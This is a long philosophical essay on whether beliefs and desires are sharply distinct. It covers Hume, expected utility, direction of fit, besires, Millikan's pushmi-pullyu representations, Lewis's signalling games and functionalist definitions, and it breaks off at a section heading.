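# Beliefs and Desires in Agents: Is the Distinction Sharp?

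## What are beliefs and desires, and what would a sharp distinction be?

People ordinarily explain what someone does by two kinds of mental state, beliefs and desires. A belief is a state that represents how the agent takes the world to be, and a desire represents how the agent would like it to be. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, represents these as two functions, one that assigns a probability to each way the world might be and one that assigns a number to each result the agent might get. Some philosophers and decision theorists hold that every agent has both kinds of state and that no state could be both a belief and a desire. Others suspect that the division is in how we describe agents rather than in the agents themselves.

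### Explaining an action

In an example adapted from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* (2021), a woman walks to a shop to buy food. She is hungry, or perhaps she wants to impress someone with a dinner. She also believes that the shop sells food, that it is to the left, and that she will need money. She wouldn't go without both the desire and the beliefs. She would stay at home if she learned that the shop had closed an hour ago, even though she was still hungry, or if she had just eaten, even though she still knew where the shop was.

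The American philosopher Donald Davidson called such a pair a primary reason, made up of a belief and a pro-attitude, his term for any favourable attitude towards doing something. In one of his examples, described in University of Notre Dame notes on Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a man flips a switch and the light that comes on alerts a burglar. He turned on the light intentionally but did not alert the burglar intentionally, though one movement of his finger did both, because he wanted the light on and had no wish to alert anybody. So the pair can be used to identify what the agent was intentionally doing, as well as to predict that his finger would move. Davidson also held that primary reasons cause the actions they explain, which makes them real states of the agent and not just a flattering account given afterwards.

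Both words need a wider sense here than usual. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses "desire" to cover everything that motivates an agent, from bodily cravings to moral principles. Someone who refuses a fourth slice of cake because it would make her sick acts against a craving, but not against her desires as a whole. Schwarz also does not require language for belief. Many animals represent their surroundings internally, and he thinks that degrees of belief can usefully model these representations.

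### Hume's claim

The best-known argument for distinguishing beliefs from desires comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he set out to show that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". Hume wrote about reason and passion, but later philosophers have mostly read him as claiming that a belief cannot motivate anyone to act without a desire.

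Hume considers two kinds of reasoning. Demonstration, as in arithmetic, deals only with relations between ideas. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The other kind of reasoning traces causes and effects, and Hume argues that such knowledge does not move us if we care about neither the cause nor the effect. The woman's knowledge that the road on the left leads to the shop does not move her to take it until she wants something the shop sells. Hume infers that reason cannot hold back a passion either, because only an opposing impulse could do that, and reason has none of its own. This is why he says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

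He added a second consideration, about what kind of thing a passion is. A judgement is a kind of copy: it represents something, and it is false when the copy and the original disagree. A passion, for Hume, copies nothing. When he is angry, he wrote, his anger refers to other objects no more than his being thirsty does, or his being over five feet tall. So a passion cannot be false, and in the strict sense it cannot be unreasonable. (Later philosophers speak instead of direction of fit, the idea that beliefs should match the world while agents try to make the world match their desires.)

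Two of Hume's own observations make the distinction harder to draw than his slogan suggests. He noticed that desires come and go with beliefs. I may long for a fruit because I think it delicious, and stop longing for it when you convince me that it isn't. Hume could reply that the judgement was mistaken and the longing only rested on it. But then many everyday desires are partly products of belief, and only those that rest on no further belief could be independent of it. He also conceded that some passions are calm. Kindness to children and the general appetite for good stir so little emotion that people mistake them for reason, and we know them more by their effects than by any feeling, so introspection can't reliably distinguish desires from beliefs.

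The argument also has a gap. Suppose that someone comes to believe that a walk will be pleasant, and goes for the walk. On the reading of Hume in IAI's *How Would Hume Explain Our Political Divisions?*, the belief causes a passion and the passion causes the walk. An opponent can ask why the passion is needed. If the belief always causes the passion, the walk looks the same whether the passion caused it or the belief alone did. Hume's claim that "the impulse arises not from reason" is therefore close to assuming what he needed to prove.

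### Credence, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists use numbers to represent both beliefs and desires. A credence is a degree of belief, usually written as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty that something is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and is meaningful only relative to the utilities of other outcomes. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. Some economists identify preferences with dispositions to choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take them to be judgements that explain choices. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does after each thing it might observe, such as "eat the mushroom if the field guide lists it as safe, and otherwise leave it".

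The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by credence. In symbols, for an action *a*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(outcome of *a* in *s*),

where the sum runs over the states *s*, meaning the ways the world might be that bear on how the action turns out. P(*s*) is the agent's credence in the state and u is the utility function. To find the number, take each state in turn, work out what the action would lead to in that state, multiply the utility of that outcome by the credence in the state, and add up the results. The standard theory holds that a rational agent picks an action with the highest total.

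In Schwarz's example, a forager has found a mushroom that is either a tasty paddy straw or a deadly death cap. She is fairly confident that it is a paddy straw. A good meal is worth +1 to her, going hungry −1 and death −100.

| | Edible (credence 0.8) | Deadly (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | good meal (+1) | death (−100) |
| Abstain | hunger (−1) | hunger (−1) |

For eating, the sum is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = 0.8 − 20 = −19.2. For abstaining, it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1. She should leave the mushroom alone, even though it is probably fine. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, since eating the mushroom would get her either +1 or −100, never −19.2.

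The particular numbers are partly conventional. Later in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz compares utility to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit put the zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes. If we multiply all the forager's utilities by 10 and add 5, the totals become −187 for eating and −5 for abstaining, so abstaining still wins. But the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes have to mean something, because her ranking of the outcomes doesn't determine which option wins. If death were worth −5 instead of −100, she would still rank a good meal above hunger and hunger above death, but eating would score −0.2 and win.

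A change in her beliefs can have the same effect. With the value of death back at −100, eating is the better choice once her credence that the mushroom is edible exceeds 99/101, or about 0.98. So someone who only sees her eat it cannot tell whether she was very sure it was edible or not very afraid of dying.

A second forager might have a credence of only 0.5 that the mushroom is edible, and a utility of −39.4 for death. Her total for eating is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−39.4) = −19.2, and her total for abstaining is −1. She is more doubtful than the first forager but minds death less, and these differences cancel exactly, so her total for eating is the same. Her choice depends only on which total is larger, and the figure −19.2 doesn't show how much of it came from doubt and how much from dread. An agent that had stored only −19.2 and −1 would treat this mushroom in the same way. What, then, makes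 it true that a particular belief and a particular desire lie behind a choice, rather than some other pair or no pair at all?

More choices help. We could offer each forager a small prize and let her choose whether she gets it if the mushroom is edible or if it is deadly. If each forager values the prize equally in both cases, the first will bet on edible and the second will have no preference. It is harder to say whether enough choices of this kind would always settle the matter.

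The neatness of the table is not evidence for or against a sharp distinction, because the theorist built the separation into it. Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set the pattern for such tables, separated states from outcomes at the start and made states the objects of belief and outcomes the objects of desire. In a rival theory of 1965, Richard Jeffrey made the same propositions the objects of both. For example, an agent can have a view about how likely rain is and about how welcome it would be.

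### Three senses of "sharp"

People who call the distinction between belief and desire sharp or blurred may be making any of three claims.

One version of the sharp distinction is a claim about concepts, that no single state could be both a belief and a desire. Hume's contrast between copies and original existences suggests this version. An opposing tradition, which may go back to Socrates, holds that wanting something is just believing it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists that view among the serious contenders. On this view, desires are a kind of belief, so some states are both, however different beliefs and desires may feel.

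Another claim is that the evidence from an agent's choices, including all those it would make in situations it never meets, fits only one combination of credences and utilities. The main tool for studying this claim is the representation theorem. Representation theorems show that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks its options as if it were computing their expected utilities from a probability function and a utility function. Some of these theorems also show how many pairs of functions fit the agent's preferences.

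Savage's and Jeffrey's frameworks differ in how far preferences determine probabilities. Savage's theorem derives a single probability function, assuming, among other things, that an outcome is equally desirable in every state. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem for Jeffrey's framework, but it generally allows several probability functions, some of which may even differ on which of two propositions is more probable. Schwarz writes in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* that preferences in Jeffrey's framework fix at most the product of a proposition's probability and its value, not each factor separately.

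The remaining claim is that one part of the agent carries its picture of the world, another carries its goals, and either could change while the other stayed the same. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor doubts that this is true of humans. She points to the many connections between brain regions and to the way that talking and reflecting change what people value. Even a region that seems to hold values, she suggests, may work like a learned action-value function, which estimates how good each action is in each situation without separately recording what the action leads to. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, by the AI company Conjecture, similarly argues that defenders of a model that separates the two have to add another noise term each time people fail to behave as it predicts, and that a simpler guess is that values and beliefs never existed independently. Both arguments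 rest on plausibility rather than on an experiment that changed one part and checked whether the other changed.

Establishing one of these claims does not establish the others. Belief and desire could be different concepts without being separate parts of an agent, just as mass and volume are different concepts but not separate parts of a stone. Nor does a unique description of an agent show that it has corresponding internal mechanisms. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* stresses that rational agents "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility. An agent that held only an enormous list of which option to choose from each pair could satisfy all of Savage's conditions, and his theorem would still assign it exactly one probability function.

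Storing probabilities and utilities separately does not guarantee a unique description of an agent's behavior either. Taylor shows how to construct, from one such agent, a second that always acts the same way. The construction doubles the weight of some possible worlds, rescales the probabilities so that they again add up to 1, and halves the utility of whatever happens in those worlds. Both agents store their probabilities and utilities separately, but we cannot tell from their choices which agent has which set. And if Socrates was right, the utilities are themselves beliefs about what is good.

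## Do beliefs and desires fit the world in opposite directions, and can one state do both?

Anyone who claims that no state could be both a belief and a desire needs a way to tell the two apart. How a state feels can't be the test, since Hume's calm passions are hardly felt. Most philosophers who have looked for a criterion have started from a shopping story in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

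### Two lists

A man shops with a list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up the same, but a mismatch means something different for each of them. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, he corrects his mistake by altering his list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If the shopper's list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine, it would be absurd for him to cross out "butter", because his mistake was in what he bought.

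Later philosophers took the detective's list as a model of belief and the shopper's as a model of desire. Mark Platts gave an influential version in *Ways of Meaning* (1979). He wrote that beliefs aim at truth, so falsity is a decisive failing in a belief and we should discard false ones. Desires aim at being realised, but a mismatch with the world as it is now is neither a failing in a desire nor a reason to give it up. Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*, list the principles such theories share. One, exclusivity, is that mental states that are about something have one of two directions of fit, mind-to-world or world-to-mind. Others are that a state succeeds when the right fit comes about, and that one side ought to match the other.

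The direction-of-fit metaphor is hard to interpret. Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, points out that experience affects both our beliefs and our desires, and that both affect what we do, so opposite directions of fit can't be opposite directions of causation. He compares an agent to an autopilot with a stored map and a stored destination. Both are settings that make the rudder respond to satellite signals, so they seem to play the same role if we consider only how they help steer the boat. Platts's "should" is no easier to interpret, since the weather isn't at fault if it stays dry when I want rain.

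### Smith's test

The philosopher Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, tried to replace the metaphor with a difference in how the two states behave. In the version Petersson quotes, from Smith's later book *The Moral Problem* (1994), a belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that not-p, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to bring it about that p. Suppose the woman on her way to buy food believes the shop is open and wants it to be. When she sees that the shutters are down, she loses the belief but keeps the desire, and she may knock on the door.

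Smith used direction of fit to defend Hume. Someone who has a motive has a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, which is what a desire is. Hopes and wishes seem to have the same direction of fit without being desires, but Smith did not think this mattered much. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he restated the theory using Davidson's broader term "pro-attitude".

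Counterexamples to direction-of-fit accounts are easy to find. A father who watches a film of his son stealing a car may go on believing that his son is innocent, so his belief survives contrary evidence as a desire is supposed to. A desire can also disappear as a belief is supposed to, as when a football fan stops wanting his team to win because it is four goals down and winning seems hopeless. Sobel and Copp (2001) raised both kinds of objection in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. Petersson notes that Hume had already seen half of the problem when he observed that the absence of an object sometimes strengthens our affection for it and sometimes weakens it. Other desires continue after they are satisfied, as when someone lying in a warm bath perceives that she is there, still wants to be, and keeps the hot tap running.

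Smith can reply that he described only what *tends* to happen. A lump of sugar tends to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet, and perhaps the father's love for his son interferes with a tendency that his belief still has. This seems a fair reply to the father's case, but it is less convincing for the fan, whose desire depended all along on there being some hope, with nothing interfering. Smith could answer that desires with different objects behave differently, but Petersson thinks that Smith in particular can't easily say so, because on his kind of theory a desire's behaviour also determines what its object is. Petersson accepts that Smith's description seems true of most beliefs and desires, but a rule that is true of most cases can't show that a state of both kinds is impossible.

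Another objection, from *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010), is that the phrase "a perception that not-p" makes Smith's account viciously circular, because the perception looks and works like a belief. If perceiving that the shop is shut involves believing that it is shut, then Smith has used belief to explain belief. If it only involves the shop *looking* shut, the account is false of ordinary cases. For example, two lines in a well-known optical illusion look unequal to me however often I measure them, but I still believe they are equal.

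Beliefs, like desires, can tend to bring about p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The belief makes him nervous, and he serves that way even though he doesn't want to double-fault.

Kim Frost argued in 2014 that theories of direction of fit rely on an image of symmetry, in which desire's relation to the world mirrors belief's, and that the story of the two lists does not support the conclusions usually drawn from it. It doesn't support them because the shopper's list is a better model of an intention than of a desire. The shopper made a mistake because he set out to buy butter and bought margarine, but someone who merely wants butter and has none hasn't made any mistake.

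Timothy Williamson came to a similar view for a different reason. He opened a 2000 book by treating desire as the mirror image of belief, but in 2017 he replaced desire with intention. Miracchi and Carter explain that he did so because practical reasoning starts from both desires and beliefs and produces an intention, so desire is no closer to action than belief is. *In a Fitter Direction* (Milliken 2008) concludes that we should abandon the direction-of-fit metaphor because it misleads us about the complicated roles of belief and desire.

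### Intentions and reasons

Lloyd Humberstone's "Direction of Fit" (1992) tries to explain the difference by appeal to the agent's second-order intentions, meaning intentions about her other mental states. Roughly, someone who believes that p intends not to be in that state if p is false. Someone who desires that p intends that p should come true, given that she is in that state.

Humberstone's analysis handles the case of the father fairly well. He may sincerely intend not to believe in his son's innocence if his son is guilty, but he doesn't think his son is guilty. The analysis has more trouble with desire. A man who is trying to give up smoking wants a cigarette but intends not to smoke one even if he wants to. A cat can want to go out without having any intentions about its own wants. An intention is also itself a state that the world has to fit, so the analysis explains that direction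 of fit by relying on a state that already has it. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone's analysis faces a problem similar to the standard one for Smith's.

Gregory's alternative is openly normative. It defines beliefs and desires by what they give us reason to do, not by what we tend to do. *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* (Paar 2025) quotes his definition of desire: a mental state is a desire that P if, whenever P is false, the state gives you a subjective reason to make P true. A subjective reason is roughly one that depends on how things are from the agent's point of view. The smoker's craving gives him some reason to light up, even though he has better reasons not to. The fan's desire was brief, but it gave him a reason to cheer while it lasted.

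I may, however, have a sudden urge to count the tiles on the bathroom wall, and it isn't obvious that this gives me any reason to do so. If it doesn't, Gregory has to deny that the urge is a desire. We also risk building the conclusion into the definition. Petersson suspects that direction of fit appeals to Hume's followers because it suits a norm they already accept, that we can rationally criticise our choice of means but not our most basic desires. Someone who thinks we ought to desire good things would say that a desire can fail to fit something too. She could accept that beliefs and desires affect behaviour differently and still reject Platts's claim that only beliefs have to fit how things are.

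Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, keeps direction of fit but denies that to desire a proposition is to judge that it is good. In his account, to believe a proposition is to regard it as true, and to desire it is to regard it as something to bring about. If believing that it is raining required a separate judgement that "it is raining" is true, that judgement would be another belief and would require another judgement, and so on without end. "As true" and "as something to bring about" describe how the person takes the proposition, not further propositions that she accepts. He adds that young children can want things before anyone has taught them what it is for a thing to be desirable.

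### Besires

In a 1986 essay, J. E. J. Altham introduced the word "besire" for a state that would be both a belief and a desire. Philosophers often use the word for a view they find in the work of John McDowell, who didn't use it himself. McDowell argued in the late 1970s that a virtuous person has a distinctive way of seeing situations, and that this is enough to explain why she acts. Imagine a host who notices a shy guest standing alone at a party and goes over to talk to him. A second host agrees that the guest is shy but feels no inclination to help. For McDowell, the second host hasn't fully taken in what the first has, rather than sharing her belief and lacking a separate desire. We can say that the first host wants to help, but this only acknowledges that the way she saw the guest's situation was her reason for acting.

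On Smith's definition, a state that was both a belief and a desire that p would tend both to disappear and to persist when its subject perceived that not-p. This is a contradiction only if the belief and the desire are about the same thing. The host believes that the guest needs company and wants to talk to him. Her state could disappear when she learns that he would rather be left alone, and persist while she hasn't reached him yet. Williamson makes a similar move for a different theory. Miracchi and Carter report that he treats the desire that p as a belief that p would be good. The state then has to match the facts about whether p is good, while the world has to match the state as regards p itself. *Against representations with two directions of fit* (2014) rejects the idea that anything could have both directions, but this objection has to address states that have a different direction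 for each of two propositions.

Smith accepted that his definition did not rule out besires of this kind, and in *The Moral Problem* he relied instead on an argument about depression. Suppose a woman has visited a sick neighbour every week because she thinks it right. She then becomes severely depressed. She still says she ought to visit him and can still explain why, but she no longer has any inclination to go. Smith, who borrowed such cases from Michael Stocker, argued that her belief has survived without the motive. If so, the belief and the motive were separate states even when she had both.

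McDowell's defenders can reply that her way of seeing the situation has changed too. Perhaps depression dulls her sense of how lonely the neighbour is, and she now only repeats an opinion she used to hold more fully. This is possible, but it can look like an excuse. If she remembers every fact about the neighbour, draws the same conclusions from them and corrects anyone who gets them wrong, it is hard to say what her view of the situation lacks apart from the motive itself.

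Even if her belief is exactly the same, it doesn't follow that there were two states before. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. If someone cuts the wire to the boiler, the strip still bends but the heating stays off. Before the cut, a single strip both registered the temperature and controlled the heating. Depression might likewise cut off one effect of a single state and leave the others intact.

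Smith's argument shows that the belief does not guarantee the motive, which is enough to refute anyone who defines a besire as a belief that *cannot* exist without motivating. It does not show whether the woman, when healthy, had two states or one state with two kinds of effect that illness can remove separately. To decide that, we would need to know more about what produces each effect than we can learn from what she says and fails to do.

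Noggle (1997), in *The Nature of Motivation*, reaches a similar conclusion from more ordinary failures, such as knowing that one would be better off changing the cat's litter but being unable to get motivated. Those who think that beliefs can motivate on their own only have to say that every motive comes from some belief, not that every belief of the right kind produces a motive. A belief might, for example, fail to get into working memory and so never reach the processes that lead to action. Hume's followers can say the same about beliefs and desires that fail to produce a further desire.

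Bromwich sets out a worry about this kind of defence. If a moral belief motivates only when other things are equal, then motivation seems to need something outside the belief, and the motive no longer seems part of the belief. But desires also need other things to be equal. Someone who wanted tea before an operation does not get up and make it under anaesthetic, and we don't infer that her desire lacked any motivating force of its own. Smith himself still accepts Hume's picture. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, published thirty years after the book, he explains actions by desires and separate beliefs about how to satisfy them.

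### Wanting, valuing and believing good

The arguments about depression assume that belief and desire are definite items inside a person, so that one of them could be missing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that having an attitude is more like living a certain way. To believe that gold is more valuable than molybdenum is to be ready to say so, to swap molybdenum for gold, to be happier when someone gives you gold, and to think other people sensible when they make the same swap. He argues that this is also almost exactly what it is to value gold over molybdenum, or to want gold more.

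Schwitzgebel's main example is a nineteen-year-old neighbour he calls Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and regretted that he couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan generally lived as these facts suggest, we could say that he wanted the truck more than the degree, valued it more, or believed it more important, and much the same facts about him would make each statement true. The words differ in emphasis, since "wanting" suggests impulse and "believing good" suggests reflection. This is why a dieter can say that she wants a cupcake but doesn't think it would be good to eat it. Schwitzgebel regards such cases as unusual, and thinks we could just as well say that the dieter really wants not to eat the cupcake and is fighting an impulse.

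Schwitzgebel says only that wanting something and believing that it would be good nearly coincide. He doesn't claim that beliefs in general are like desires. A sick man who wants to be well is in a very different state from one who believes that he is well. Schwitzgebel's claim is also weaker than the claim that a desire simply is a belief about what is good, which David Lewis argued against with a proof from decision theory.

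Even so, a person can want one outcome while believing another would be better, without any psychological oddity. A mother may believe it would be better for two strangers' children to survive a shipwreck than for her own daughter to, and still want her daughter to live. Schwitzgebel answers that "better" has a less impartial sense, in which she does think her daughter's survival better. That may be right, but it makes the overlap between belief and desire less surprising, because we now seem to be choosing the sense of "better" that matches what she wants. Velleman adds examples of disaffected, silly and even satanic agents who pursue things without seeing any good in them.

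Much also depends on Schwitzgebel's theory of attitudes. He accepts that if the mind stores beliefs and desires as separate sentences in an inner language, then wanting a thing and believing it good are different states, however often they occur together. His examples show that we can describe people in everyday terms without distinguishing the two, but they don't show what happens in Ethan's mind.

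### States that tell and direct

Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains mental states by their biological functions, thinks that many simple creatures have representations that both describe the world and direct action. In a 1995 paper, she called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end. A honeybee's dance in the hive shows other bees where there is nectar and sends them there. A hen's food call signals food to her chicks and brings them to eat it.

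Millikan classifies a representation by its function rather than by what it tends to cause. The bee dance describes the location of the nectar because it can perform its function only if the nectar is there. It also directs the bees because its function is to get them to that place. The nervous tennis player is no longer a problem, because making him double-fault is not the function of his belief. A dance that sends the bees to an empty field still has its function, just as a heart that fails to pump blood does.

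Millikan thinks a pushmi-pullyu representation is a single state rather than a belief and a desire combined. The dance guides the bee's flight directly, so the bee doesn't have to learn where the nectar is, consult a desire for nectar, and then decide to fly. To have a separate belief, an animal would need to store a fact before it has a use for it, and later combine it with one goal or another. This takes extra machinery, so she thinks pushmi-pullyu representations are the more primitive kind. She thinks people still have some. In my intention to go to the dentist on Tuesday, for example, both directions of fit concern the same visit. The intention gets me there, and it also represents where I will be, so I can plan the rest of the day around it.

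A simple game invented by David Lewis makes it easier to see when a signal describes and when it directs. Lewis used such games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could acquire meaning without prior agreement in words. A sender can see whether it is raining, but a receiver indoors cannot. The sender shows a red or blue flag, and the receiver then takes an umbrella or leaves it. Both get 1 if the receiver takes it in the rain or leaves it when it is dry, and 0 otherwise.

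The sender has four possible rules for choosing a flag, because each kind of weather can be paired with either colour. The receiver likewise has four rules for responding. Of the sixteen combinations, only two always succeed. In one, the sender shows red in the rain and the receiver takes the umbrella on seeing red. In the other, they use blue for rain instead. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, the remaining combinations succeed half the time or never.

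Suppose the sender and receiver use a red flag for rain. The flag appears exactly when it is raining, and the receiver takes the umbrella exactly when the flag appears. So the flag carries as much information about the weather as about the act, and nothing in the game settles whether it means "it is raining" or "take the umbrella".

Lewis suggested that the answer depends on who has to use judgement. A signal works as a statement if the receiver decides what to do in light of it, and as an order if the sender works out what the receiver should do and the receiver just does it. In 2007, Simon Huttegger built this idea into evolutionary models and proved results about how populations in them come to use the two kinds of signal. If the receiver has some choice and sometimes travels by car, she may see the red flag and leave the umbrella at home. The flag still goes with rain but no longer always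 goes with taking the umbrella, so "it is raining" is now the better reading.

Kevin Zollman's 2011 model adds a second receiver and does not require anyone to deliberate. For example, a lookout on a beach might signal to two stalls, one selling umbrellas and one selling ice cream. The umbrella stall should open only in the rain, and the ice cream stall only in the sun. The lookout could use either of two codes.

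| Weather | Stall that should open | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Umbrellas | red to both | red to umbrellas, blue to ice cream |
| Sun | Ice cream | blue to both | blue to umbrellas, red to ice cream |

In code A, red always goes with rain, but one stall responds by opening and the other by staying shut, so the natural translation of red is "it is raining". In code B, whichever stall sees red opens, whatever the weather, so red is better translated as "open". Suppose someone found a red flag on the sand and didn't know which stall it was for. If the lookout used code A, they could work out the weather but not what the stallholder did, and if the lookout used code B, the reverse.

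The umbrella seller could not tell which code was in use. Under both codes, she sees red and opens when it rains, and sees blue and stays shut when it is sunny. The codes differ only in the ice cream seller's flags and responses. If the same is true inside an animal, we can't find out whether a state is more like a belief or a command by looking at only one situation that causes it and one action it produces. We also have to find out what else in the animal uses that state, and whether it leads to the same action each time.

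## Can beliefs and desires be defined by the work they do?

The umbrella seller's red flag looked like both a description and a command, and only the other stall's flags and responses showed which it was. Functionalists think something similar is true of the mind. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain functional role, meaning its typical causes, effects, and interactions with other states. On this view, a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief, just as a mousetrap is whatever catches mice, whether with a spring or glue. If beliefs and desires play different roles, we could tell them apart without relying on introspection or metaphors about fit.

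### Steering by a map

In 1929, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as a map by which we steer. A town map doesn't determine where its user goes. Two people can use the same one to reach different places, and a tourist needs no new map if she decides to have lunch instead of visiting the museum. A belief is likewise useful for many purposes, so it is hard to describe what it does without mentioning desires.

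Desire is just as hard to define without mentioning belief. On the simplest definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers, an organism desires p if it tends to act in ways that bring p about. A woman with a stutter would then want to stutter. The usual fix is to say that she wants something if she tends to do whatever she *believes* will bring it about. This excludes her stutter, which doesn't depend on her beliefs about what would make her stutter, but it also makes the definition of desire depend on belief.

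In *Inquiry* (1984), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. In the definition quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), someone desires that P if she is inclined to do things that would make P true, supposing that her beliefs are correct. She believes that P if she is inclined to do things that would get her what she wants, supposing that P and the rest of her beliefs are correct. Suppose the woman on her way to buy food turns left. By these definitions, she counts as wanting food because turning left would get her food if the shop were where she thinks it is. She counts as believing that the shop is on the left because turning left would get her what she wants if the shop were there.

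Graham Oddie objects to the definition of desire with the example of Radioman, who has a chip in his brain that makes him turn on a radio within reach whenever he believes he can. Radioman fits the definition, but he may not care whether any radio is on. A functionalist can answer that the chip does only a small part of what a desire does. Someone who wanted radios to be on would cross the room to reach one, keep thinking about it until it was on, and then feel pleased. This answer makes the definition of desire longer, but desire and belief are still defined in terms of each other.

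### Defining both words at once

David Lewis avoided the circle by defining all the words together. Imagine that common sense had only two mental terms, "rain-belief" and "dry-desire", and made three claims about them:

1. Rain in front of a person's eyes normally causes the rain-belief.
2. A recent soaking normally causes the dry-desire.
3. The rain-belief and the dry-desire together normally cause the person to pick up an umbrella, and neither does so alone.

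To get a definition, we replace both terms with variables. There are two states, x and y, such that rain in front of the eyes normally causes x, a recent soaking normally causes y, and x and y together, but neither alone, normally cause the person to pick up an umbrella. The rain-belief is x and the dry-desire is y. The definition mentions rain, eyes, soakings and umbrellas but nothing mental, so someone who had never heard either term could use it to look for the two states. If a neurologist found two patterns of brain activity with these causes and effects, those patterns would be the belief and the desire. Elliott (2023) explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis described this method for three terms, L, M and N, and called the result a package deal.

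The third claim applies to x and y in the same way. If we kept only that claim, we could swap the states in any pair that fitted it and the pair would still fit, so the claim wouldn't determine which state was the belief. In the toy theory, only the states' causes determine that. The words "neither alone" also imply that there are two states, so a thermostat with a single metal strip contains no such pair.

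For Lewis, if nothing in the brain plays the roles perfectly, the terms refer to whatever comes closest, provided it comes close enough. According to Elliott, Lewis also often treated a person's entire system of beliefs and desires as the state that has a role, and left open whether the system divides into smaller pieces with contents of their own. So a joint definition can distinguish the concepts of belief and desire even if the brain does not store beliefs and desires separately.

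The theory that defines the terms has to be one that people share. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, describes it as a mass of common-sense platitudes, which also make the empirical claim that human beings have states that behave as the platitudes describe. A set of lecture slides, *We Need a Shared Understanding*, argues that common sense is too varied for this. People say that their phones want and think things, and in a 1944 study by Heider and Simmel, participants attributed intentions and characters to moving geometric shapes. Different people may also have different models of the mind. Lewis could compare common sense to grammar, which speakers follow without being able to state it, but this wouldn't show that everyone shares one theory of beliefs and desires, because speakers of different languages follow different grammars.

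### The walker without an umbrella

In 1957, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each pointed out a problem for behaviourists, who hoped to define beliefs by what people do. What a belief leads someone to do depends on what she wants, so any belief is compatible with any behaviour if we adjust the desires. Suppose a woman walks out into the rain without her umbrella. She may think it is dry outside and want to stay dry, or she may know it is raining and enjoy getting wet. She may also know it is raining and hate getting wet, but think umbrellas attract lightning. The same difficulty arose with the two foragers, since different combinations of doubt and dread gave eating the mushroom the same expected utility.

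We could watch her for longer. If she steps outside, shrieks and runs back for the umbrella, she probably hadn't known about the rain. But she might have known about it and misjudged how unpleasant it would be, or wanted to amuse a neighbour.

A joint definition explains how the words can have meanings without circularity, but it does not solve this problem, because many assignments of beliefs and desires might satisfy it. Lewis (1983) proved this in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* for a simplified agent that has credences and utilities for whole possible worlds, updates its credences on evidence, and does whatever has the highest expected utility.

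In two possible worlds, the walker sees, hears and does exactly the same things all her life. In the first, the places she never visits are ordinary. In the second, horrible things happen wherever she isn't looking. A sensible interpretation might give the first world a credence of 0.39 and a utility of 10, and the second a credence of 0.01 and a utility of −30. A perverse interpretation swaps the two pairs of numbers, so that she thinks the hidden horrors 39 times as likely as the ordinary world and likes them much better. The total credence is still 0.4 and the average utility, weighted by credence, is still (3.9 − 0.3)/0.4 = 9. No evidence could favour one world over the other, because she would have the same experiences in both, and her choices depend only on the total and the average. The perverse interpretation therefore fits everything she does or would do. Lewis's model leaves out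 intentions, changes in basic values and limits on reasoning, and he only conjectured that adding them would make no difference.

### Charity

Davidson faced a similar problem about language. Suppose a stranger utters the same unfamiliar sentence whenever it rains. It may mean that it is raining, or that the sun is out, in which case she is wrong every time. An interpreter therefore has to work out her meaning and her beliefs at the same time. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) explains this by comparison with decision theory.

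Davidson's remedy was the principle of charity, which Quine, following Wilson, had endorsed for translating the speech of an unfamiliar people. Davidson says, in a phrase Lewis quotes, that we should try to find the speaker consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". If rain is running down the walker's face, we should assume she believes it is raining and explain the missing umbrella by her desires.

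Under the principle of charity, interpreters rely on their own opinions about what is true and good as well as on the walker's behaviour. On Elliott's reading, Davidson held that to have certain beliefs and desires just is to be someone to whom a correct use of such principles would assign them, so interpreters are not discovering beliefs that exist independently of these principles.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if nobody could have beliefs unless most of them were true, scepticism would be too easy to dismiss. We would never need to worry that we are wrong about the external world or about whether other people have minds. McGinn finds it absurd that a theory of interpretation could stop those worries from arising.

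### Karl and the saucer of mud

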